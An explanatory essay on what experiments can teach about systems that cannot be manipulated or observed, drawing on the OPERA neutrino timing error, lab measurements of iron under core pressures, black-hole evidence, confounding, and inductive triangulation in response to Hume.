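# What experiments can show about systems that cannot be manipulated or observed

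## From the system in the laboratory to the system in question

Scientists often experiment on one thing to learn about another that they cannot reach. Konôpková, McWilliams and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core, some 2,900 kilometres down. In *Direct measurement of thermal conductivity in solid iron at planetary core conditions* (2016), they describe squeezing an iron foil four thousandths of a millimetre thick between two diamonds, at up to 1.3 million times atmospheric pressure, and timing a pulse of laser heat as it crossed the metal.

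The foil is the source system, which the experimenters work on, and the iron in the core is the target system, which they want to learn about. In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, the philosophers Evans and Thébault (2020) distinguish two ways in which such an experiment can succeed, using terms close to those of the social sciences. Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment justifies its conclusion about the source system. External validity is the degree to which it justifies a conclusion about the target system. A team could measure its foil perfectly and still be wrong about the planet, for example because the foil was solid and almost pure iron while the outer core is a molten alloy. If the measurement of the foil is wrong, the team has no sound basis for a conclusion about the core, so Evans and Thébault treat internal validity as typically necessary for external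 validity, though not sufficient.

Few experiments are meant to teach us only about the system in the laboratory. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) point out in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that every experiment relies on extrapolation unless the experimenters care only about internal validity. For example, a chemist melts one sample of a compound to learn about the compound in general.

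### A result about a cable

To establish internal validity, experimenters have to show that their instruments work, that the assumptions linking a reading to a quantity hold, and that the result is typical of the system rather than a statistical fluke. Showing that it is typical usually means measuring several similar systems. Some of this work relies on unwritten craft knowledge that experimenters pass from one generation to the next. One of Evans and Thébault's examples of failure is OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered.

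In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that its neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. According to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011), the measured arrival time, based on more than 15,000 neutrino events, was 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light's would have been, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. The discrepancy was about six times the combined uncertainty, far too large to attribute to chance. The team had measured the distance the neutrinos travelled to within 20 centimetres and spent months looking for an instrumental cause without finding one.

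The main cause was a badly connected optical cable. A time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface reached the underground detector through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre, and the team corrected for the delay using a value from 2006 and 2007. When physicists measured the delay again in December 2011, it had grown by 73.2 nanoseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the poor connection let less light through to the device that turned light pulses into electrical ones, and the weaker pulse took longer to trip the electronics. The detector's counters therefore reset late, and the neutrinos received time stamps that were too early. A clock oscillator that ran fast by about one part in eight million pushed the result the other way. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5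 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, so there was no measurable difference.

Before anyone had found the cable, the collaboration repeated the measurement with pulses three nanoseconds long, so that it could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) recorded in an update that November that the anomaly remained. The repeat removed a doubt about when the neutrinos had set out, but it used the same fibre and the same clock, so it reproduced the same error. ICARUS, a neighbouring detector, caught seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam, all consistent with the speed of light. Because ICARUS had its own timing system, those seven were a better check on OPERA's clock than OPERA's own 15,000.

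Cosmic rays provided another check and showed when the fault began. They produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, which sometimes travel almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain, crossing OPERA and then a second detector, LVD, about 160 metres further on. Adam and colleagues report that the difference between the times recorded by the two detectors jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre.

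So physicists could learn nothing about neutrinos from the 60.7 nanoseconds. For months they could learn nothing about the apparatus from it either, because nobody knew that the apparatus was the source. OPERA's published uncertainties covered the errors its members had thought of, and the bad connection shifted the timing by about ten times their whole allowance for systematic error.

### Data, phenomena and what lies out of reach

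OPERA's time stamps were data, while the speed of neutrinos is a phenomenon. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988) introduced this distinction and illustrates it with the melting point of lead. If an experimenter repeatedly measures the same sample with the same thermometer, the readings, which are the data, scatter. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. The experimenter estimates this figure from the mean of the readings, assuming that many small disturbances act independently and raise a reading as often as they lower it. No single reading has to equal the melting point. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at that temperature, but not why one reading came out slightly high, since that depends on the purity of the sample, the placing of the sensor and how quickly the observer noticed that melting had begun.

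An experimenter can hope to carry a phenomenon from source to target because it can recur elsewhere, whereas data belong to one set-up on one occasion. In the iron experiment, the data were temperature traces from the two faces of the foil. The phenomenon was iron's thermal conductivity, which Konôpková and colleagues obtained by adjusting a computer model of the heated cell until the computed temperatures matched the traces.

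Evans and Thébault call a quantity observable when we can read its value directly with the senses. In this strict sense, thermal conductivity is unobservable, as are most of the phenomena of modern physics. Evans and Thébault sort unobservable phenomena into three kinds, according to what an experimenter can do about them.

Some phenomena are manipulable, meaning that an experimenter can change them. Electron spin is the standard example. In the Stern–Gerlach experiment, a magnet deflects a beam of particles according to their spin, and the data are spots on a screen. Nobody can change how much spin an electron has, but an experimenter can change its direction and observe the effect on the spots. The experimenter therefore affects the phenomenon, and the phenomenon affects what the experimenter observes.

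Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that detectors on Earth can pick up, but nobody can act on the black holes themselves. Such phenomena are accessible, in that we can detect their effects, but not manipulable. Most are too far away, too far in the past or too big to interfere with. The structure of the Earth's core, which geophysicists study through seismic waves, is another example.

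That leaves phenomena with no effects that we can detect. Some are inaccessible in principle, at least according to current physics, such as whatever happens behind a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Others are inaccessible only in practice. The example that matters most to Evans and Thébault is Hawking radiation, the faint thermal radiation that black holes should emit according to theory. For known black holes, it would be far colder than the background radiation that fills space.

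The classification applies to phenomena rather than whole objects, so one object can have phenomena of several kinds. Physicists can detect a black hole's merger, but they cannot in practice detect its Hawking radiation, and they cannot detect its interior even in principle.

A phenomenon that is inaccessible in practice may become accessible as instruments improve. Evans and Thébault count a phenomenon as inaccessible in practice if there are good physical reasons to think that it will remain so within contemporary science and near-future technology, and they concede that this is vague. Merging black holes were undetectable until 2015, when instruments first became sensitive enough to detect a merger. A better instrument could therefore make any argument that assumes nobody can detect something obsolete. Claims that a phenomenon is inaccessible in principle are more secure, but only as secure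 as the physical theory that rules out access.

### What carries a conclusion across

Whenever scientists reason from cases they have examined to cases they have not, they assume that the two are alike in some respect. Philosophers call such an assumption a uniformity principle. Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, discussions have often treated it as one grand principle, that nature is uniform. Evans and Thébault side with more recent authors who think that working scientists rely on many narrower ones:

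- **Place.** Phenomena nearby resemble phenomena far away.
- **Time.** Past phenomena resemble future ones.
- **Same kind.** These electrons resemble other electrons. Reasoning on this basis is intra-type inference.
- **Different kind.** A phenomenon in one kind of system resembles a phenomenon in another kind, perhaps made of quite different material. Reasoning on this basis is inter-type inference.

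Scientists also rely on place and kind together, as when an astronomer assumes that stars too distant for their light to have reached us are like the stars we see.

The inference from the foil to the core relies mainly on the same-kind principle, that iron in one place behaves like iron in another. The simplest laboratory inference, from one sample of copper to copper in general, relies on it too. But a nail on a workbench is also iron, and its conductivity at room temperature would be a poor guide to the core's. Sameness of kind supports an inference only when the two samples are alike in whatever affects the phenomenon, which is why Konôpková and colleagues worked so hard to reach high pressures. Their highest, 130 gigapascals, is close to the 136 at the top of the core.

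The boundaries between kinds of system are also less obvious than they look. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich discuss a view on which two systems count as the same kind, at a higher level of abstraction, if their modelling frameworks have the same mathematical form. (A modelling framework is the set of equations and assumptions that scientists use to describe a system under given conditions.) A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electrical circuit would then be the same kind of thing, an oscillator. The view matters for analogue experiments, in which physicists work on one kind of system to learn about another kind described by equations of the same form. A large part of the dispute about these experiments is whether the shared form makes the two systems alike in the relevant respect.

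### Raising a probability and making it high

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, helps to say what an experiment adds. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

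The odds after the evidence, on the left, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An experiment then gives a result that has a 50% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 99 and the probability rises to just under 5%. The hypothesis is almost five times as probable as before but still very probably false.

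"Confirmation" can mean two things. In Bayesian work, evidence is usually said to confirm a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all, as the result in the example does. In everyday speech, a confirmed hypothesis is one that we now have good reason to believe, and the result in the example falls far short of that. Three such results would raise the probability past 50%, and six would raise it past 99%, but only if their errors were independent. OPERA's short-pulse run was not fully independent evidence, because it used the same clock as the first run.

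Evans and Thébault use two grades of success, both of which require more than raising a probability. A theory is well supported when scientists may treat its empirical consequences as likely to be true in the relevant domain, and established when they may treat them as true. They suggest that these grades correspond roughly to probabilities above 0.5 and above 0.99. They admit that the numbers raise familiar problems, since it is hard to say which starting probabilities are reasonable or how high a probability must be to justify full belief.

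The rule also shows where external validity enters the inference. Let *H* be a claim about the target and *E* a result from the source. If nothing connects the two systems, *E* is equally probable whether *H* is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and *E* leaves the odds on *H* unchanged, however precise the measurement. A uniformity principle supplies the connection, and any doubt about the principle moves the ratio back towards 1.

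Philosophers disagree about what limits the support that an experiment can give to a claim about a target that nobody can change or even detect. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich defend, for analogue experiments, a version of the view that experiments can support claims only about what we can manipulate or observe. They trace the difficulty to the inaccessibility of the target. Evans and Thébault hold instead that experiments can support claims about a target as far as inductive triangulation can remove reasonable doubt about the inference from source to target. Inductive triangulation means supporting one pattern of inductive reasoning with one or more different and independent patterns.

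## What manipulating or observing the target adds

People usually find out what a switch does by flipping it or, if they can't, by watching what happens when someone else does. On one view, experiments can only tell us about systems that we can manipulate or observe, and several philosophers have given reasons for a limit of this sort.

### Creating phenomena

*Extragalactic Reality* (Hacking, 1989) argues for antirealism about astrophysics, the position that its theories may be excellent guides to what we see in the sky but give us no good reason to believe in the objects they describe. Hacking thinks laboratory scientists are better placed because they create phenomena, meaning that they produce regular effects isolated from the complex mix of causes outside the laboratory, whereas astronomers can only "save" phenomena, an old expression for devising a model that fits the appearances.

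Creating phenomena matters to Hacking because experimenters can use the things they study as tools. Physicists, for example, make beams of electrons with their spins lined up and use them to investigate other things, such as the weak nuclear force. Hacking argues that someone who uses electrons this way can hardly doubt that they exist, whatever happens to the theories about them. As Allzén (2023) explains in *Extragalactic Reality Revisited*, this argument was attractive because many theories that made successful predictions turned out to be false, which makes predictive success a shaky reason for belief. Using a thing successfully is supposed to be a better reason to believe in it, but we don't have that reason to believe in galaxies because nobody can use them as tools.

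Hacking's argument is about whether things exist. Experimenters usually want to know how a thing behaves, and they can be sure it exists while knowing little about its behavior. Geophysicists, for example, accept that the Earth's core contains iron but want to know how well that iron conducts heat. Someone who thinks that experimental knowledge in general, and not just knowledge of existence, requires manipulation therefore needs an argument about evidence. There are two good candidates.

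### Knowing in advance that it is a raven

Okasha (2011) argues in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws* that an experiment can support a law of the form "all Fs are G" when observing the same facts may not. An experimenter makes something F and then checks whether it is G. If the law is true, it must be G, so finding that it is G makes the law more probable, unless the experimenter was already certain of the result. An observer who comes across an object that is both F and G also learns that it is F, which the law does not imply. The discovery may therefore leave the law's probability unchanged or even lower it.

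Ravens are one of Okasha's examples, and invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a birdwatcher considers only two possibilities. Either one bird in a thousand in the local forest is a raven and all ravens are black, or one bird in ten is a raven and half of them are black. The first bird to appear is a black raven, which had a chance of 1 in 1,000 on the first possibility and 1 in 20 on the second. The likelihood ratio is 1/50, so the black raven is strong evidence that some ravens are not black. If the birdwatcher instead goes to a sanctuary that holds only ravens, the first bird is certain to be black on the first possibility and has an even chance of being black on the second. The ratio is then 2, so seeing a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black.

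One might object that Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether someone learns two facts together or one after the other. In the forest, learning that the bird is a raven multiplies the odds on the law by 1/100, and learning that it is black then doubles them. Okasha accepts this but replies that an experimenter does not treat the first fact as evidence. To test whether impure water boils above 100 degrees Celsius, a chemist adds impurities to pure water. The chemist knew the water was pure and made it impure, rather than discovering that it was, so the impurity cannot count for or against the law.

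The sanctuary example is awkward for anyone who wants this argument to favour manipulation, because the birdwatcher there has manipulated nothing. Okasha responds by calling both the visit and Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition to the island of Príncipe rudimentary experiments. Eddington measured starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse, to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend it. Although he had no control over the starlight, he could travel to a place where measuring it would bear on the theory.

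If that is enough for an experiment, astronomers routinely do experiments. Boyd and Matthiessen (2023), in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, say that every scientific form of data gathering they know of is deliberate in this way. Okasha's reasoning is sound, but it favours knowing what one is looking at before checking the property in question, and manipulation is one way to know that.

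Manipulation also lets experimenters produce combinations of conditions that nature has not supplied. *Re-Assessing the Experiment/Observation-Divide* (Boge 2024) illustrates this by adapting another of Okasha's examples. Suppose that all the rocks in the solar system that could fall to Earth happened to be large. Observers would only ever find large meteorites, and they could not tell whether a law ruled out small ones or there were no small rocks to fall. Someone able to drop a small rock from space could find out. But nature can also produce conditions that experimenters cannot, which is why physicists call the universe the poor man's accelerator.

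### Cause and confounder

The second argument is about causes. A confounder affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which makes the two vary together even if one does not cause the other. When an experimenter sets the supposed cause, the confounder no longer affects it.

Suppose a thousand people have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely. A drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Doctors tend to save the drug for the patients who need it most, so they give it to 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones. In a second version, an experimenter assigns the drug by tossing a coin. The table gives the number who recover in each group, assuming that the coin splits both kinds of case evenly.

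| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose: drug | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Doctors choose: no drug | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Coin chooses: drug | 225 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Coin chooses: no drug | 200 of 250 | 100 of 250 | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Anyone who only watches the doctors sees 58% of treated patients recover against 72% of the untreated, and may conclude that the drug does harm. The coin reveals a benefit of ten points. In symbols, let *R* be recovery, *D* taking the drug and *s* the severity of the disease, and let *do*(*D*) mean that someone has intervened to give the drug:

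$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_s P(R \mid D, s)\,P(s \mid D)$$

$$P(R \mid do(D)) = \sum_s P(R \mid D, s)\,P(s)$$

Both lines use the same recovery rates for mild and severe disease and differ only in how they weight them. The first uses the shares of mild and severe cases among people whom doctors chose to treat (20% mild, 80% severe), and the second uses the shares among everyone (50% each).

An observer could have counted everything in the second line. If the doctors wrote down how ill each patient was, a statistician can take the 90% and the 50% from their records, weight them equally and get 70% without randomising anyone. This works only if severity is the sole confounder and was recorded. If the doctors also favoured patients with supportive families but didn't record it, the calculation would be wrong and nobody could tell from the records. Randomising deals with confounders even if nobody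 has thought of them.

This is a real advantage, as Boyd and Matthiessen grant. They add that it is greatest where scientists know least about the possible confounders, as in trials on people. Where scientists know more, they can often do without it. Boyd and Matthiessen cite astronomers who studied what sets active galaxies apart by comparing them with inactive ones matched for shape and brightness. Matching controls only for the differences the astronomers thought to match, so its reliability depends on their knowledge of galaxies.

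An intervention can also destroy evidence. Assigning the drug by coin toss shows what it does, but breaks the connection between severity and treatment, so nobody could learn from the trial that doctors prefer to treat the sickest. Boyd and Matthiessen report a more formal case from the literature on causal modelling, in which observers can detect an unmeasured common cause of two variables from how the two vary with others, but an experimenter who sets the first variable no longer can.

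### Control over a typical sample

Currie and Levy's *Why Experiments Matter* is probably the best general defence of experiments. They argue that experiments have special power to confirm hypotheses because experiments combine control with what they call specimenhood. Control means isolating a system, changing chosen properties while holding others fixed, and being able to repeat the procedure. A specimen is an instance of the target that is typical in the properties the hypothesis is about.

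In the 1660s, Isaac Newton did an experiment to find out whether white light is uniform or a mixture. He let a beam of sunlight through a hole in a shutter and spread it into a spectrum with a prism. A second hole let a small part of the spectrum through to a second prism, which bent it again. As Newton turned the first prism, sending different colours through the second hole, the light landed in different places on the far wall. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts. He could turn the prism as finely and as often as he liked, so he learned how the bending varied, not just that it varied. His conclusion applied to sunlight in general because nobody had reason to think the light at his window was unusual.

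The account requires both control and a sample of the world, and each requirement excludes some kinds of study. Computer modellers have control, but a model is not a sample of the world, so relying on it means trusting the theory that went into it. Observers in the field may have excellent specimens but cannot control the conditions. Natural experiments fall in between. For example, parasitism has evolved many times among flowering plants, so a biologist who wants to know whether it speeds up molecular evolution can treat each parasitic lineage as a separate trial. Currie and Levy accept such evidence but think natural cases rarely include enough repetitions with fine enough variations.

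Boyd and Matthiessen doubt that anyone has counted whether experiments yield more data than observation does. Mass extinctions are rare, but cosmic rays arrive continuously, at a higher rate than experimenters could easily match. They would rather judge a method by how many rival hypotheses scientists can distinguish with its results. That depends on factors such as how clear the signal is, how well scientists understand whatever else contributes to the data, and how wide a range of conditions they can distinguish. Neutrino astronomers, for example, cannot control the sources of the neutrinos they study. Their IceCube observatory uses a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole to detect the light given off when neutrinos from space interact with the ice. A proposed successor in the Pacific would be larger and so catch more neutrinos, but it would also pick up light from glowing sea creatures.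 Whether it would be a better detector depends on how well physicists can account for that light.

Sometimes controlling the conditions of a study distorts its results. Boge discusses the studies at the Hawthorne plant of the Western Electric Company, published in 1939, in which researchers dimmed the lights to see how productivity would change. Productivity did not fall until the room was about as dark as a moonlit night. Later analysis suggested that the attention the workers received had raised their motivation enough to make up for the bad light. A researcher who watches people without their knowledge avoids this error. An experimenter can disguise the purpose of a study, but participants may still suspect something and behave differently.

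Defenders of experiment can argue that it is better in principle, since astrophysicists who could smash galaxies together at will would surely learn more about how galaxies form than they can by looking. Boyd and Matthiessen reply that a superiority nobody could ever make use of does not help scientists choose a method. Their reply is fair as advice to scientists, but the superiority still matters when judging how much confidence the available evidence deserves, because an impossible experiment may be the only thing that would have exposed a particular mistake.

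### Limits on what we may believe from observation

Other philosophers think the important distinction is whether something can be observed or detected. The strictest of these views is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in 1980. For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about observable things, and seeing with the unaided eye is the clear case of observing. He allows that the theory's claims about unobservable things may be true, but holds that the evidence never obliges us to believe them. A serious argument for this view is that two theories can agree about everything observable and disagree about the rest, in which case no observation could show which is right.

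Constructive empiricism limits experiments more severely than a defender of laboratory work would want. Thermal conductivity is unobservable in the laboratory foil too, so a constructive empiricist must be as cautious about the foil's conductivity as about that of the Earth's core. The view therefore gives no special reason to distrust the inference from source to target.

Norton (2025) raises three further objections in *Why not Big-E Empiricism*. The first is that any border between observable and unobservable is arbitrary, since a continuous physical process connects the thing under study to the person who learns about it. The second is that scientists often trust theory more than observation. In 1988 a team reported biological activity in antibody solutions that it had diluted by a factor of up to 10<sup>120</sup>. At that dilution almost certainly no antibody molecules remained, and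 chemists were right to believe in molecules and doubt the report. *Nature*, which had published the report, sent investigators, who judged the result spurious. The third objection is that it is irrational to acknowledge strong inductive evidence for something unobservable and then decline to believe in it. This would not persuade van Fraassen, because he denies that there is a cogent account of inductive support.

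A more moderate position allows belief in unobservable things as long as we are in causal contact with them. Evans and Thébault call this "detectionist" realism and attribute versions of it to Jody Azzouni and Anjan Chakravartty. In Chakravartty's version, as Allzén describes it, the more causal contact we have with something, the more strongly we should believe in it. Belief should be strongest for things we can manipulate, weaker for things we merely detect, and weakest for speculation. Chakravartty separates detection properties, which causal processes connect to our instruments, from auxiliary properties, which a theory adds. Physicists kept believing in the electron's negative charge while their other ideas about the electron changed dramatically, as one would expect if the charge was the part they had detected. New instruments can turn an auxiliary property into a detection property,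 but Hawking radiation is well beyond what current instruments can detect.

### Black holes

Black holes are a good test of these limits, because nobody can manipulate one and most astrophysicists are convinced that they exist. The first one found was Cygnus X-1. In 1970, the Uhuru satellite recorded an intensely flickering source of X-rays close to a visible star. Astronomers inferred that the X-rays came from hot gas falling from the star onto a small, unseen companion. The companion could have been a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star. In 1974, two physicists calculated that no neutron star can have more than about 3.2 times the mass of the Sun. By the mid-1980s, astronomers had combined more than 55 observations to show that the companion was much heavier than that.

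Physicists can measure the masses of two merging bodies from gravitational waves alone, and set a lower limit on how compact the bodies are. Merging black holes produce a short signal, which physicists call a chirp. On 17 August 2017 the two LIGO detectors in the United States picked up a longer signal, lasting about 100 seconds, and seconds later the Fermi space telescope detected a burst of gamma rays. More than 70 observatories then recorded radiation across the whole spectrum from the source, some 130 million light years away. The radiation showed that matter was present, as one would expect from two neutron stars but not from two black holes, which should have given off no such radiation.

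Nobody arranged this event or can visit the place where it happened, but several kinds of instrument with different weaknesses agreed about it. A merger of black holes is harder to confirm, since there should be no light to look for. Allzén points out that physicists identify the merging bodies by elimination, since they are too massive to be neutron stars and general relativity allows no other candidate. The mass limit for neutron stars is also theoretical. It is based on relativity and general principles about causality and stability, because no laboratory can reproduce matter at such densities. A later calculation lowered the limit from 3.2 solar masses to 2.9. But a body of ten solar masses is too heavy on either figure, so considerable uncertainty about the limit doesn't affect the conclusion.

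Manipulation would still help. Boge notes that experiments on black holes might give physicists a better chance of finding departures from relativity. Without such experiments, physicists can study only the masses and spins that occur in nature. This limits which questions they can answer, but they still have strong evidence that black holes merge.

Allzén concludes that nobody can consistently believe in black holes and hold the views of Hacking or Chakravartty. Gas emits the X-rays, and astronomers infer the black hole only from theory and by ruling out alternatives. Whether the conclusion applies to Chakravartty seems to depend on how strictly one reads "detection". On a strict reading, only the radiation is detected, and detectionists have to give up one of the better-supported claims in astrophysics. A looser reading would count a merger as detected because it shakes the instruments,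 but the shaking alone does not show that a pair of black holes caused it. Physicists need theory and elimination to establish that, and once detectionists accept such reasoning as part of the case, they need to explain why it could never be sufficient on its own.

### Manipulating something and manipulating the target

Much of the case for manipulation confuses the question of whether scientists have to manipulate something to learn about a target with the question of whether they have to manipulate the target itself.

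Researchers can nearly always test their instruments, even when they cannot manipulate the target. The OPERA physicists found their bad connection by remeasuring the delay in the fibre, and astronomers can test and recalibrate a telescope even though they cannot move a star. Sandell (2010), in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, argues against Hacking that astronomers do experiment, and that the question depends on what exactly an experimenter manipulates. Allzén suggests that Hacking could, on his own view, believe in the matter that makes up distant objects, since physicists manipulate particles of the same kinds on Earth. But he would then have to trust astrophysical theory about what those objects consist of, which his realism was meant to avoid.

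None of the arguments shows that the answer to the second question is yes. Newton's source was a few beams of light in a darkened room, and his target was sunlight everywhere. Currie and Levy require control over the source and a good reason to think it typical of the target. The source must also be a sample of the target kind, though it need not be made of the same material, since what makes something a predator, for example, is not what it is made of. Richard Lenski's laboratory has bred *E. coli* bacteria for decades, and the results are experimental evidence about *E. coli*. According to Currie and Levy, when biologists use the same bacteria to learn about large-scale evolution, the bacteria may serve as a model, and the conclusion is less secure. The requirement that the source be a sample of the target kind is a much more serious obstacle for analogue experiments than the fact that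 nobody can manipulate a black hole.

Boyd and Matthiessen do not settle the second question either. They compare ways of studying a given system and deliberately set aside cases in which researchers manipulate one system to learn about another. Evans and Thébault address those cases, and their view allows that manipulating or accessing the target can be very useful. If geophysicists could measure the conductivity of the core directly, they would no longer have to assume that the core resembles the foil, and a difference nobody had thought of would show up in the measurement.

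Manipulating the target and observing it remove different errors. Randomising removes confounding, including confounding by causes that nobody has recorded, and measuring the target removes mistakes about how closely it resembles the source. Sometimes the same error can be removed in another way. For example, a statistician with good records of how ill the patients were can adjust for those differences. Without such records, randomising may be the only remedy. When scientists cannot measure the target, they need another reason to believe that it resembles the source, one that would still hold if their first reason turned out to be wrong.

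## Checking one kind of inductive reasoning with another

Evans and Thébault think that scientists can often find such a reason by using a different kind of inductive reasoning from the one they started with. They call reasoning inductive if its conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee, as nearly all conclusions from experiments do. Their account starts from David Hume's argument that nobody can justify inductive reasoning.

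### Hume's problem

Every loaf of bread that someone has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. According to the reconstruction in Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume thought that this expectation presupposes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. He argued that reasoning alone cannot prove this presupposition, because such reasoning can establish only what nobody can conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive of a loaf that looks like the others but is poisonous. He argued that experience cannot support it either. Unexamined cases have resembled examined ones so far, but that is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past, which is part of what the argument is supposed to support. Hume concluded that no argument supports the presupposition.

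One reply to Hume is that he treated many uniformity principles as one. An argument for one of these principles can rest on another without being circular. But the other principle also needs support, and so does whatever supports it. Evans and Thébault concede that this replaces a circle with an endless regress, and that doing so may not weaken the sceptic's position.

Another reply is that the circle Hume found may be harmless. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circularity in 1953, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains them. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, which makes it useless as a reason to believe the conclusion. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. For example, someone might infer from the past success of most inductions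 that most inductions succeed, which is itself an induction. Logicians do something similar when they defend their most basic rules of deduction, because they have nothing more basic to argue from.

Evans and Thébault hold that a rule-circular argument is not vicious as long as using the rule does not guarantee a favourable verdict on it. Induction passes this test, because if most past inductions had failed, the same rule would have led us to conclude that most inductions fail. But much worse rules also pass. A counter-inductivist, for example, expects unexamined cases to differ from examined ones. Since most counter-inductions have failed, the counter-inductivist concludes that most will succeed from now on. This favourable verdict was not guaranteed either, because a record of success would have led to the opposite conclusion. Passing the test therefore does little to show that a rule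 is reliable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we may trust a way of reasoning until it is shown to be unreliable, and that counter-induction has a long record of false conclusions. This is a sensible policy, but treating that record as a reason to distrust counter-induction already relies on induction. David Papineau, whom Henderson quotes, concedes more, saying that the argument was "not supposed to do very much". It cannot persuade a sceptic, but people who already reason inductively can use it to check that their beliefs about their own reasoning are consistent.

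### From time to place, and from place to kind

Scientists hardly ever have to persuade Hume's sceptic, who doubts all induction. A geophysicist may doubt that iron in a laboratory is a good guide to iron in the Earth's core, but still expect the laboratory's instruments to work tomorrow as they did today. A colleague can then use the kinds of induction the geophysicist accepts to argue for the kind in doubt, without arguing in a circle. Evans and Thébault call this inductive triangulation.

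In one example, reasoning from the past to the future supports reasoning from local phenomena to distant ones: the distant phenomena that people observed in the past regularly resembled local ones, so in the future distant phenomena that nobody has yet observed will also resemble local ones. In another, reasoning from local things to distant ones supports reasoning from observed members of a kind to unobserved members: the distant electrons that people have observed resemble local electrons, so all unobserved electrons resemble observed ones.

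More evidence of the same sort would not have the same effect. Suppose someone doubts whether things of one kind generally resemble each other, and a physicist answers that iron atoms in the foil and in the core are made of the same kinds of particles. This is true, but it relies on an inference from some members of a kind to others, which is what the doubter questioned. Evans and Thébault would have the physicist appeal instead to place, or to the past experiments and observations that scientists used to calibrate the laboratory conditions.

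A long record of successful comparisons is a good reason to expect the next comparison to succeed. It is a weaker reason to expect anything about places where nobody can make a comparison, because the record includes only places that somebody could examine. For a target that will stay out of reach, the argument from time to place therefore needs a further step from places we can examine to places we cannot.

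The argument from place to kind has a different weakness, because astronomers assume some sameness of kind when they collect the evidence for it. Atoms of each element emit and absorb light at a characteristic set of wavelengths, and astronomers identify hydrogen in a distant galaxy by matching its light to that of hydrogen on Earth. The two principles are therefore less separate than they look. The evidence still counts, because the match could have failed. Hydrogen has many wavelengths in fixed proportions, and if distant atoms behaved differently, the whole pattern would probably not have appeared.

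Triangulation also cannot show that the reasoning someone starts with is any good. Suppose some people reason counter-inductively about time but haven't made up their minds about place. Distant phenomena have resembled nearby ones in the past, so they conclude that distant phenomena will stop resembling nearby ones, and they become counter-inductivists about place as well. They have triangulated correctly, but their conclusion is absurd. Triangulation passes confidence from one kind of reasoning to another, so it is useful only if the first kind deserved that confidence.

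### Which doubts are reasonable

Evans and Thébault use triangulation to define which doubts matter. In a scientific context, a doubt about a particular piece of inductive reasoning is reasonable if further inductive reasoning can reduce it, and unreasonable otherwise. Hume's scepticism and the suspicion that all our experience is an illusion are unreasonable in this sense. Evans and Thébault call them unreasonable because nobody can analyse how scientists reason without accepting some induction, not because they think such doubts are foolish.

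Their two grades of success depend on this definition. They call a theory well supported when scientists have removed some of the reasonable doubt about it, and established when scientists have removed almost all of it. They think a theory can sometimes become well supported without triangulation, but that establishing one plausibly always requires it.

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 are only tentative, and they have two problems. First, whether the same evidence takes a theory past a threshold can depend on the probability someone starts with. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 raises a probability of 20% to 95%, but raises 1% only to 45%. Second, scientists using the 0.99 threshold could treat each of two theories as true but not the two together. If two unrelated theories each have a probability of 0.991, the probability that both are true is about 0.982.

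The definition of reasonable doubt is a more serious problem, because it counts a doubt as reasonable only if scientists can reduce it. Some people worry that no evidence could bear on whether an inaccessible target resembles the source. If they are right, the definition makes their doubt unreasonable, and Evans and Thébault can disregard it. Yet this worry is one of the main reasons for thinking that experiments cannot teach us about inaccessible targets.

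The OPERA experiment shows how odd this is. Physicists who suspected a fault in the detector's timing had a reasonable doubt, since they could measure the delay in the optical fibre again, and eventually did. If a fire had destroyed the fibre, the clock and all the records the day after the announcement, and no other detector had timed the beam, nobody could ever have reduced the suspicion. So by the definition, the fire would have made the suspicion unreasonable.

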